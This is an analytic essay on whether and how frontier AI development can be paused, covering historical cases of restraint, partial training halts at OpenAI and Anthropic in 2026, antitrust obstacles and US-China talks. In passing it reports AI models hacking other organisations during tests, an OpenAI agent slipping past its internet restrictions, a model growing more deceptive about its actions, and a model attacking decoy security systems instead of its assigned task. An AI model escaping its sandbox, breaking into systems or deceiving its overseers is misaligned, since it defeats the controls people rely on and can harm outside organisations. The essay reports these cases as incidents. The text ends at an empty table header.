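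Other scientists doubt the danger itself. Some point out that immune systems already recognise certain sugars in both left- and right-handed forms. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, put mirror life at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, though he wants the research and discussion to continue.

### Restraint before profits arrive

These fields had few laboratories, little money at stake and no open military rivalry, so their pauses may be a poor guide to AI. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves, "but commercial rivals rarely hold back". The rivals in 1974 were mainly scientific. A single agency paid for most American work on recombinant DNA, and according to the Asilomar statement, the technique had no practical application yet.

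Genome editing shows that rules made in this early period can matter later. Many countries had laws or strong norms against gene-edited babies before anyone could profit from them, so Origin has to convince Congress to change the rules before it can sell anything in the United States. If clinics had opened first, their opponents would have had to persuade Congress to close them. He Jiankui's breach also didn't force other scientists to catch up, because no country became less safe when a foreign laboratory edited an embryo.

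This is only modest evidence about what happens once a technology becomes profitable. Preventive's $30 million is tiny by the standards of AI companies, and no startup has yet had a safe, profitable product that the law stopped it from selling. The real test would come if clinics abroad began offering embryo editing successfully.

Scientists gave up the goal of creating mirror life even though they had wanted it and had won funding to pursue it. They lost rather little, because they could make mirror molecules in other ways. The dispute over ribosomes begins where the research might become profitable. If the warning is right, mirror bacteria resemble Grace's "suicide race", in which nobody has a reason to build even if a rival does. But a government might see a reason to build them if it thinks it can control the result. RAND warns that someone who thinks they can control mirror life might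 pursue it as a weapon. It advises the United States to work with China on preventing this, because an agreement only among allies could provoke a competition.

AI companies already have products, investors and customers, so it is too late to restrain them before any profits arrive. There may still be time to restrain narrower things that nobody sells yet, such as fully automated AI research, though companies have already automated part of that work.

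### Technologies that people abandoned

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has looked for examples of restraint well beyond biology. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he describes technologies that governments or companies delayed, dropped or never built. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons that would scatter radioactive dust, and a 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed. States also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Maas has also compiled a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which need further study.

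The abandoned nuclear programmes are the best answer to the point about military rivalry, since nuclear weapons had obvious value. But some of the countries that gave up their programmes could rely on an ally's weapons, and the United States and China can't rely on an ally in the same way for AI.

Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint has been. The weapons that governments rejected are less well known than the ones they built, and appear in footnotes or secret files. Later observers may also assume that a government dropped a technology because it would never have worked, when the real reason was risk, a treaty or public pressure.

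His list could also mislead in the other direction, because some of its cases were not deliberate choices to hold back. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them, and weavers went without the flying shuttle for thousands of years, apparently because nobody had thought of it. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but weak batteries could explain much of it.

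Maas finds that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He considers these conditions weaker or absent in AI. A list of abandoned technologies also can't show how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out the technologies that people tried to hold back and couldn't.

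## AI companies, from the 2023 pause letter to the delays of 2026

AI companies are in something close to a repeated game with no last round. They release new models every few months, each can see how good the others' models are, and no release so far has knocked a leading company out of the race. They also have much more money at stake than the biologists of 1974 did. When campaigners asked them to pause in 2023, none announced that it would. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each halted or delayed some of their most advanced work, without any agreement that their rivals would do the same.

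### The 2023 letter and Anthropic's promise to pause

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published the pause letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute asked all the important developers to pause for six months in a way that outsiders could verify, and governments to step in if the companies wouldn't act quickly.

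Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but it continued other work. Google was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, by May and released it in December. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched an AI company, xAI, less than four months later. Nobody released a model clearly better than GPT-4 during those six months, which could have looked like compliance, but models take so long to build that release dates are poor evidence of whether companies paused briefly.

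Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because companies would have had no good use for the time. The models of 2023 had little ability to deceive people or act on their own. He compared studying their alignment (how well a model does what people intend) to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. That is a reasonable point about alignment research, but work on tools for deliberately slowing AI down could have started in 2023 without more powerful models. AI company employees complained in July 2026 that the world still lacked those tools.

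In its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also promised to define its fourth level of safety measures, including the warning signs it would test for, by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025, it had set only general thresholds for the fourth. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had revised the system in October 2024.

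In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. It explained that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Prasad and Welch make a similar argument against an American pause, but their concern is China rather than careless companies.

That June, Anthropic called for a global pause. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, describes Anthropic's pledge at the time as applying only if every rival slowed down too, so that it "never has to be kept, because one of them never will". If every company makes such a pledge, they can all keep racing while they wait for one another, whereas a player following a grim trigger strategy starts by holding back.

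From February to June, Anthropic chose on its own to withhold Mythos, a finished model that was unusually good at hacking, from general release. Amodei later wrote that the delay probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

### The summer's incidents and halts

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, had 1,224 signatures when it first appeared and now has 1,386. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the labs would start designing these tools before the government got involved.

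Over the next two months, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI was the first, disclosing an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). In its research clusters, it first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored this work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*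 (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

On 7 August OpenAI said its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at that level and safe enough to release. It had restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

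Anthropic also stopped some of its hacking tests and riskier training environments in August after its own incidents. It later resumed most of the training, according to *Axios* (2026), a summary of Axios reporting by the Azerbaijani news agency Report.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was recursive self-improvement, which he thought had made AI advance much faster since about the summer. A University of Cambridge paper gives some support for this. Between about March and August, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that its models completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which did little damage, but Amodei feared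 that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models show researchers what can go wrong.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the replies came within hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. At a staff meeting, Altman had already raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

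None of them offered to stop. Altman said progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejected a coordinated slowdown, saying each lab already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. Meta's chief AI scientist, however, had signed the July statement. Jensen Huang of Nvidia thought market forces were enough (Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

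### OpenAI's second pause and Anthropic's delay

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the restrictions that should have kept it off the internet, and used it to ask a public chatbot questions. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested its systems further, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*.

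On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and was more deceptive about its actions. The next day Altman introduced GPT-6.1 Sol, an upgrade to another of the company's models, and a set of always-on agents to compete with Meta's, according to CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026).

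On 26 October, Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its stock market listing that it had delayed the pretraining of a new model by more than a month. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. The company wanted better protection against theft of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026).

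On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress. He now also gave better alignment as a reason, and said no incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

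| | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks; its largest planned run until 28 August | Smaller runs, other research, customer products |
| Anthropic, August | Some hacking tests and high-risk training environments | Other training |
| OpenAI, late September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models; release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Launches of GPT-6.1 Sol and new agents |
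| Anthropic, November to January or later | Pretraining of its next model; general release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models, including two it released on 9 November |

All of these halts fit the definition of a pause, but each covered only part of a company's work, and none stopped a company from selling AI.

### What six weeks costs

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China. Anthropic probably loses less than that, because it can keep improving its existing models while it waits to pretrain the next one.

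The delay looks smaller given how fast Anthropic is moving. METR, which examined the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If the company stopped all work for six weeks and kept up the doubled pace for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still make as much progress as in 92 weeks at the old pace, compared with 104 weeks if it never stopped.

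Other forms of restraint had more visible drawbacks. OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Engineers had to do substantial work to rebuild the research systems. Altman said OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Jain said OpenAI would concentrate on making future models safer instead of releasing GPT-6.1 Astra.

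Anthropic's investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement. But that is weak evidence that investors rewarded caution, because they had known since October about a delay of more than a month. MSCI was also adding the shares to its global stock indexes that day, so index funds had to buy them.

Amodei thinks a full pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

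The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the first argument only counts against a pause that China doesn't join. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everybody. The other two arguments would still apply to such a pause. But the last depends on Anthropic recognising in time that it could no longer build AI safely, and Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why it would.

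### Whether rivals followed

Companies copied one another most readily when doing so took little time. Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with much the same access as employees, and Altman made the same promise within three hours. Amodei calls this kind of competition a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. According to Mowshowitz, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators the full access it promised.

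I know of no rival that held back training because OpenAI or Anthropic had. Anthropic's partial halts in August followed its own incidents.

Google kept releasing models although Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's essay. Between mid-October and 18 November it released four Gemini 4 models, and it says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Google had probably begun work on those models before September, so their release doesn't show that it took advantage of its rivals' delays. If it did exploit the delays, the results would appear in its 2027 models.

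The companies that held back lost little ground. OpenAI released Astra in early September, within weeks of its first pause, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes people hailing it as a "generational leap". Anthropic had a disappointing third quarter after giving up part of its lead, but its revenue still grew by 45% in three months, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. This supports the claim that a competitor who falls behind can catch up, at least after pauses of a few weeks. No leading company has tried a six-month pause, so the effect of one is unknown.

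The halts also don't look much like cooperation in a repeated game, because they didn't depend on what rivals would do. OpenAI held back mainly because its own models had got out of control or failed its tests, problems it would have had reason to fix even without a rival. Anthropic's delay protects its lead as well as the public, since a thief could give a competitor the weights of Anthropic's best model.

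### What the sceptics say

Tech Trenches argues that the delay is mostly marketing. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai likewise treats Anthropic's earlier call for a slowdown as part of a long effort to strengthen its market position through a reputation for safety.

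But Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Marketing also seems a poor explanation for why OpenAI cancelled a flagship model days or weeks before release and announced that the model had become more deceptive. Evaluators inside the companies could answer the complaint about secrecy if they had enough access to check training schedules and were free to publish their findings.

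Others suspect that the leading companies want rules that would protect them from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that only large labs can afford the lawyers such rules require, so they would end up writing the rules and shutting others out. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Both companies have since held something back voluntarily, which partly meets his challenge. Le Pogam's objection applies to the laws the companies want but not to these delays, because delaying one's own model doesn't shut anyone out. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, gives a different reason for distrust, saying that OpenAI worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits while it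 was warning the public about AI.

Some critics think the companies are doing far too little. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, said neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". How much a delay of a few weeks helps depends on what companies achieve during it. In OpenAI's tests, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after decoy security systems 56% of the time instead of doing its assigned task, while Astra never did. OpenAI credits several long-running projects for the improvement, so the short pause can't have produced all of it. The improvement also didn't last, because before the end of September another agent had got round its restrictions and Astra's successor had done worse on alignment. Short delays may help a company fix known faults, but these results give little reason to think they solve alignment for the next model.

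### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

If the companies tried to slow down together, they might break the law. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay better products could closely resemble an agreement to produce less, which courts usually treat harshly. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, accusing them of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled.

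Good intentions may not protect AI companies that agree to a pause from antitrust law. An American engineering society once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978, on the grounds that it could not justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies would want to make a very similar argument for a pause.

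Economists use the theory of repeated games to explain price-fixing as well as arms control. A cartel survives if its members can agree on terms, watch one another and punish cheats, and competition law tries to stop them from doing so. A pause agreed among AI companies would also depend on terms, monitoring and punishment. Companies may still slow down independently, follow a rival's public example, or lobby the government together for rules. Irving proposes that one company begin a pause alone and end it if others don't follow. This would be legally riskier if the company negotiated with its rivals about joining.

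Amodei wants the government to grant antitrust waivers, while Altman says OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption or a new law to begin (The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*). They are mostly talking about different things. Altman was referring to steps a company can take without anyone else's consent, such as admitting evaluators or improving its monitoring. Amodei also hopes that the leading labs will agree on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports, and such an agreement would carry the greatest legal risk.

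A waiver would let willing companies agree but couldn't make the others join. Zuckerberg has already refused, so Meta could keep training at full speed while its competitors waited. If Congress set the limits, American companies would have to follow them whether or not they agreed with one another.

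## The United States and China in 2026

An American law could make American companies slow down together, but it wouldn't bind Chinese ones. The Trump administration treats this as a decisive objection to slowing down. On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios. Yet since June the administration has held back several American models without any matching promise from China, and since May it has been arranging talks with Beijing about the dangers of AI.

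### Bessent's two claims

Bessent predicts that China would carry on if America paused, and claims that falling behind would be ruinous. The Straits Times reported him saying that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", and that America's large defence budget wouldn't protect it. His argument depends on both claims. If China stopped too, neither country would fall behind, and if a short lag did little harm, America could pause alone for a while.

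Bessent's prediction is plausible if America pauses alone. China has put hundreds of billions into AI through state-led funds and wants the technology in 90% of its key industrial sectors by 2030, according to WVIA's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). When Amodei proposed pacing the frontier, a Chinese government spokesperson called the idea unfair and an attempt to hold back Chinese competition. But the prediction doesn't cover a pause that both countries agree to and can check. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, points out in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that Bessent's refusal assumes China won't cooperate, so Chinese cooperation might change his position.

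News organisations reported the second claim in slightly different words, which have different implications for a pause. In Axios' version, nothing else matters if China were to "pull ahead", while in The Straits Times' version, the danger is that China might "pull away". If any Chinese lead would be ruinous, America can't risk a six-month halt, because that could use up its whole lead. If only a large and growing lead would be ruinous, a halt of a few weeks is fairly safe.

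China's experience is evidence against the stronger version. Its companies have been several months behind American ones since 2023, and China still defends itself and bargains with Washington as an equal. This evidence is less reassuring about future models, because the same lag might do much more harm.

In the repeated game, Bessent's prediction concerns how likely the rival is to hold back, and his claim about losses concerns the sucker's payoff. The worse that payoff is, the more confident a competitor must be that its rival will hold back too. An official who believes Bessent's second claim should therefore want much better evidence about what China would do, which is a reason both to ask for inspections and not to pause without them.

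Bessent also seemed to be answering Americans who object to data centres near their homes, according to The Straits Times. Twelve days later he spent 12 hours in talks with He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and AI was on the agenda.

### American controls on releases

In May Trump put off an executive order on government review of new AI models. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that" (quoted in Ferguson, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). He signed a weaker version on 2 June. It asks some companies to let the government examine their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, and companies may decline.

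Ten days later the Commerce Department acted much more forcefully, using export controls, which normally keep American technology away from foreign rivals, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI agreed to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress describes the outcome as in effect a secret licensing system. The government hasn't published the framework for its reviews, and several groups have sued to see it.

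These controls apply only to American companies. White House officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models and reportedly considered acting against Chinese open-weight models. But American technology companies objected, and the framework exempts those models. A Chinese open-weight model therefore faces fewer federal restrictions in the United States than an American company's best model does.

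The US government accepted restraint by one side once particular models seemed dangerous enough, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that America can't hold back unless China does. But delaying a release sets a company back less than delaying development, because the company can train its next model while it waits for permission to sell the last one.

On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the term Trump now prefers for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) identifies the six as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

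The two-page accord describes four layers of control. Each company is supposed to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and to make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and so does an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

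Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Business Standard notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. It also sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. That helps explain why Zuckerberg, who had rejected a coordinated slowdown, could sign the same document as Amodei, who wanted one.

The accord could still make a later slowdown easier, because outside auditors who already know a company's systems would be well placed to check whether it had stopped a training run. For now, the companies have promised to let auditors check only safety controls.

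### What China has asked for

Xi Jinping, China's leader, has repeatedly said that people must stay in control of AI, including at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes, and again at the White House on 24 September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* contrasts Xi's openness to boundaries with Trump's long opposition to them. In November Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI", according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

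None of these statements mentions slowing AI development. A government can want control over AI and still want to develop it as fast as possible. The Center for American Progress also cites the researcher Zilan Qian, who finds that Chinese sources use "loss of control" in many different senses. American and Chinese officials could therefore endorse the same phrase without agreeing on what they fear.

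China Central Television, the state broadcaster, was more specific in a post around the beginning of September, which observers widely read as setting out China's conditions for talks. The post said that the two sides should separate "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and that the United States should prove that any rules work equally well against its own companies. The broadcaster asked why Washington didn't investigate companies such as Anthropic and subject them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models. It also raised the possibility of jointly testing, and perhaps regulating, AI capabilities that could do serious harm.

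The first condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws is both a security threat and a commercial advantage. A rule that limits the threat also limits commercial competition. China could describe almost any proposed limit as an attack on its companies, and the United States could treat almost any Chinese model as a threat.

The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already met most of the second condition. It points to the restrictions on releases, investigations of OpenAI by state attorneys general, and an Illinois law that will require outside audits from January 2028. The accord has since added a promise of outside audits. But the broadcaster had also asked for public rules, and Beijing can't tell from a secret framework whether American companies face real limits. Publishing the framework would be an easy way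 to find out whether China meant its offer.

China regulates its AI companies. Since August 2023 they have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public any generative AI service that could sway opinion. In the first half of 2025 China issued as many national AI safety standards as in the previous three years, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), and its leading labs have signed a voluntary safety pledge. Like the American controls, these measures mostly concern what companies release, and they don't limit how fast companies build better models.

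The United States and China share an interest in keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal groups. Bessent reportedly wanted to discuss this in August. But this interest conflicts with China's commercial strategy of promoting open-weight models around the world, because a developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. Some experts read Xi's remarks as a hint that China might restrict open-weight models if they became a security problem, but he hasn't said so.

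Beijing's main complaint is about American export controls on chips, which it regards as an effort to hold back China's development. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States tightened the controls again. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese companies had been able to use them through local data centres. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and the rule took effect on the day of the meeting.

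### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments held one official dialogue on AI, in May 2024, before Trump returned to office. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start another. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without such talks. Xiao, who helps run a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition.

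Before the September summit, Bessent and He Lifeng discussed a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Bessent said it might cover rogue AI agents, as well as hackers and bioweapon makers who don't work for any government, according to the Greek news site Reporter. On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", claimed that China felt the same way, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department.

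At the summit, the two countries nevertheless set up a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which was to meet again by November, and agreed to create the incident channel. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's summary of both steps. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

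On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting he instead told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

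| Meeting | What the leaders agreed | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 (Biden and Xi) | Humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | One military use of AI |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To start official talks on AI | Nothing |
| Washington, September 2026 | A continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Nothing |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must take part in major military decisions, by Bessent's account | Some military uses of AI |

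The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump told the wider summit of Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could restrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But he conceded that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management, Interfax-Ukraine reported.

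### Crisis communication or arms control

The incident channel could be valuable. In July, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test attacked an American company. If they had attacked a Chinese bank instead, officials in Beijing might have suspected the American government, and a quick warning could have prevented retaliation. Both governments would benefit from such a warning regardless of which had the better models, which probably made the channel easier to agree on than any limit.

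The alert channel depends on governments being willing to report their own failures. A warning could reveal that a company had lost control of a model, or that the model existed at all. After the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. As of 17 November, the two governments hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

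The Shenzhen understanding comes closer to arms control, because it would rule out certain uses of AI. But Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", and nobody has defined "major". The understanding would also be hard to verify, because an outsider who saw a drone strike couldn't tell whether an officer had chosen the target or approved a list that an AI system drew up. Neither wording limits how capable military AI may become.

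A hotline doesn't necessarily lead to limits on weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set one up in June 1963 and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty less than two months later, but they had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958. The American and Chinese governments are not holding comparable negotiations over limits on AI. So far they have agreed on crisis communication and made two promises about the military use of AI, but they have announced no way to verify either promise.

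The planned exchange of testing methods wouldn't commit either government to stop at any level of capability, but it might matter more in the long run. Two governments can't agree to stop at a certain level until they agree on how to measure it, and shared tests could also help them decide which threats are genuine.

### Why neither side wants to stop where it is

The two countries could pause by each freezing its best models at their current level, or by agreeing on a ceiling that neither may pass. Suppose the pause lasted two years and China began three to seven months behind. China would stay that far behind throughout a freeze, but under a ceiling set at the level of today's best American models, Chinese companies would catch up within three to seven months and stay level for the remaining 17 to 21.

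America would lose its lead under a ceiling but keep it under a freeze. American officials would still worry about cheating during a freeze, since a few months of secret Chinese work could erase that lead. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

At the same summit, Trump urged Xi to join three-way nuclear arms control talks with Russia, according to a White House summary reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The United States leads China in both warheads and AI. But China is the one expanding its arsenal, so new nuclear limits would mainly restrain China, whereas a ceiling on AI would restrain American companies first.

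To Beijing, a freeze looks much as Churchill's naval holiday looked to Tirpitz, because China would have to accept second place just as it was trying to catch up. If the export controls continued, China would also come out of the freeze with fewer advanced chips than the United States. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes Victor Gao, vice-president of the Beijing think tank Centre for China and Globalisation, as saying that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance".

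Each country also has reason to think that waiting will help it. Bessent said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in making its own chips. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators say Washington asked for talks because it fears that China is gaining the upper hand. At least one side must be wrong, but it may not find out soon. Fearon's model predicts long delays when each government can hope for better terms by holding out, and these beliefs would lengthen the delays.

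### What could change their minds

A serious accident could change Washington's position quickly. Only 22 days after Trump decided to put off a voluntary review, his government issued an order that took Anthropic's models off the market. Public opinion might push in the same direction. Ferguson cites a poll in which 76% of Americans, and almost 80% of Trump's own voters, wanted AI regulated.

A smaller American lead might also make a pause or slowdown easier. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers only after the Soviet Union had caught up. But a shrinking lead could also frighten American officials into going faster, as reports of German shipbuilding frightened the British in 1909. How American officials reacted would depend largely on whether they thought China would keep an agreement.

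The Center for American Progress argues that China's leaders have a selfish reason to want restraint. A rogue AI system that caused chaos across the country could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and the party probably trusts its control over Chinese labs more than it trusts an American company that is rushing. If so, Beijing should be willing to make some concessions in exchange for slower AI development in the United States. This is a guess about what Chinese leaders think, though Xi's remarks are consistent with it.

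Easier access to chips is probably the most useful thing the United States could offer China in return. In 1922 Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because Britain and America promised not to fortify most of their islands in the western Pacific, and access to chips might similarly persuade China to accept limits on its models. But export controls on chips help preserve the American lead, which would let the United States pause briefly on its own without falling behind. Tighter controls therefore make a pause by the United States alone safer, but they also make a joint pause less likely.

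The current talks also separate chips from the subjects on which the two countries are bargaining most successfully. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that the new Board of Trade covers "non-sensitive goods", which seems to exclude AI, advanced chips and export controls. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Democrats in the new Congress, which takes office that month, have signalled they will press for stricter chip controls.

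## Proposed limits on AI development

The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI incidents and military uses, but neither has proposed a limit on how capable AI may become. The detailed proposals come from researchers and companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to cause human extinction, has drafted an agreement to halt development. Amodei wants companies to wait before using a new model to help build its successor. OpenAI suggests shared limits on capability. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang would rely on rivals' threats to sabotage each other's projects.

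| Design | What it limits | How others would notice a breach | How it ages | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
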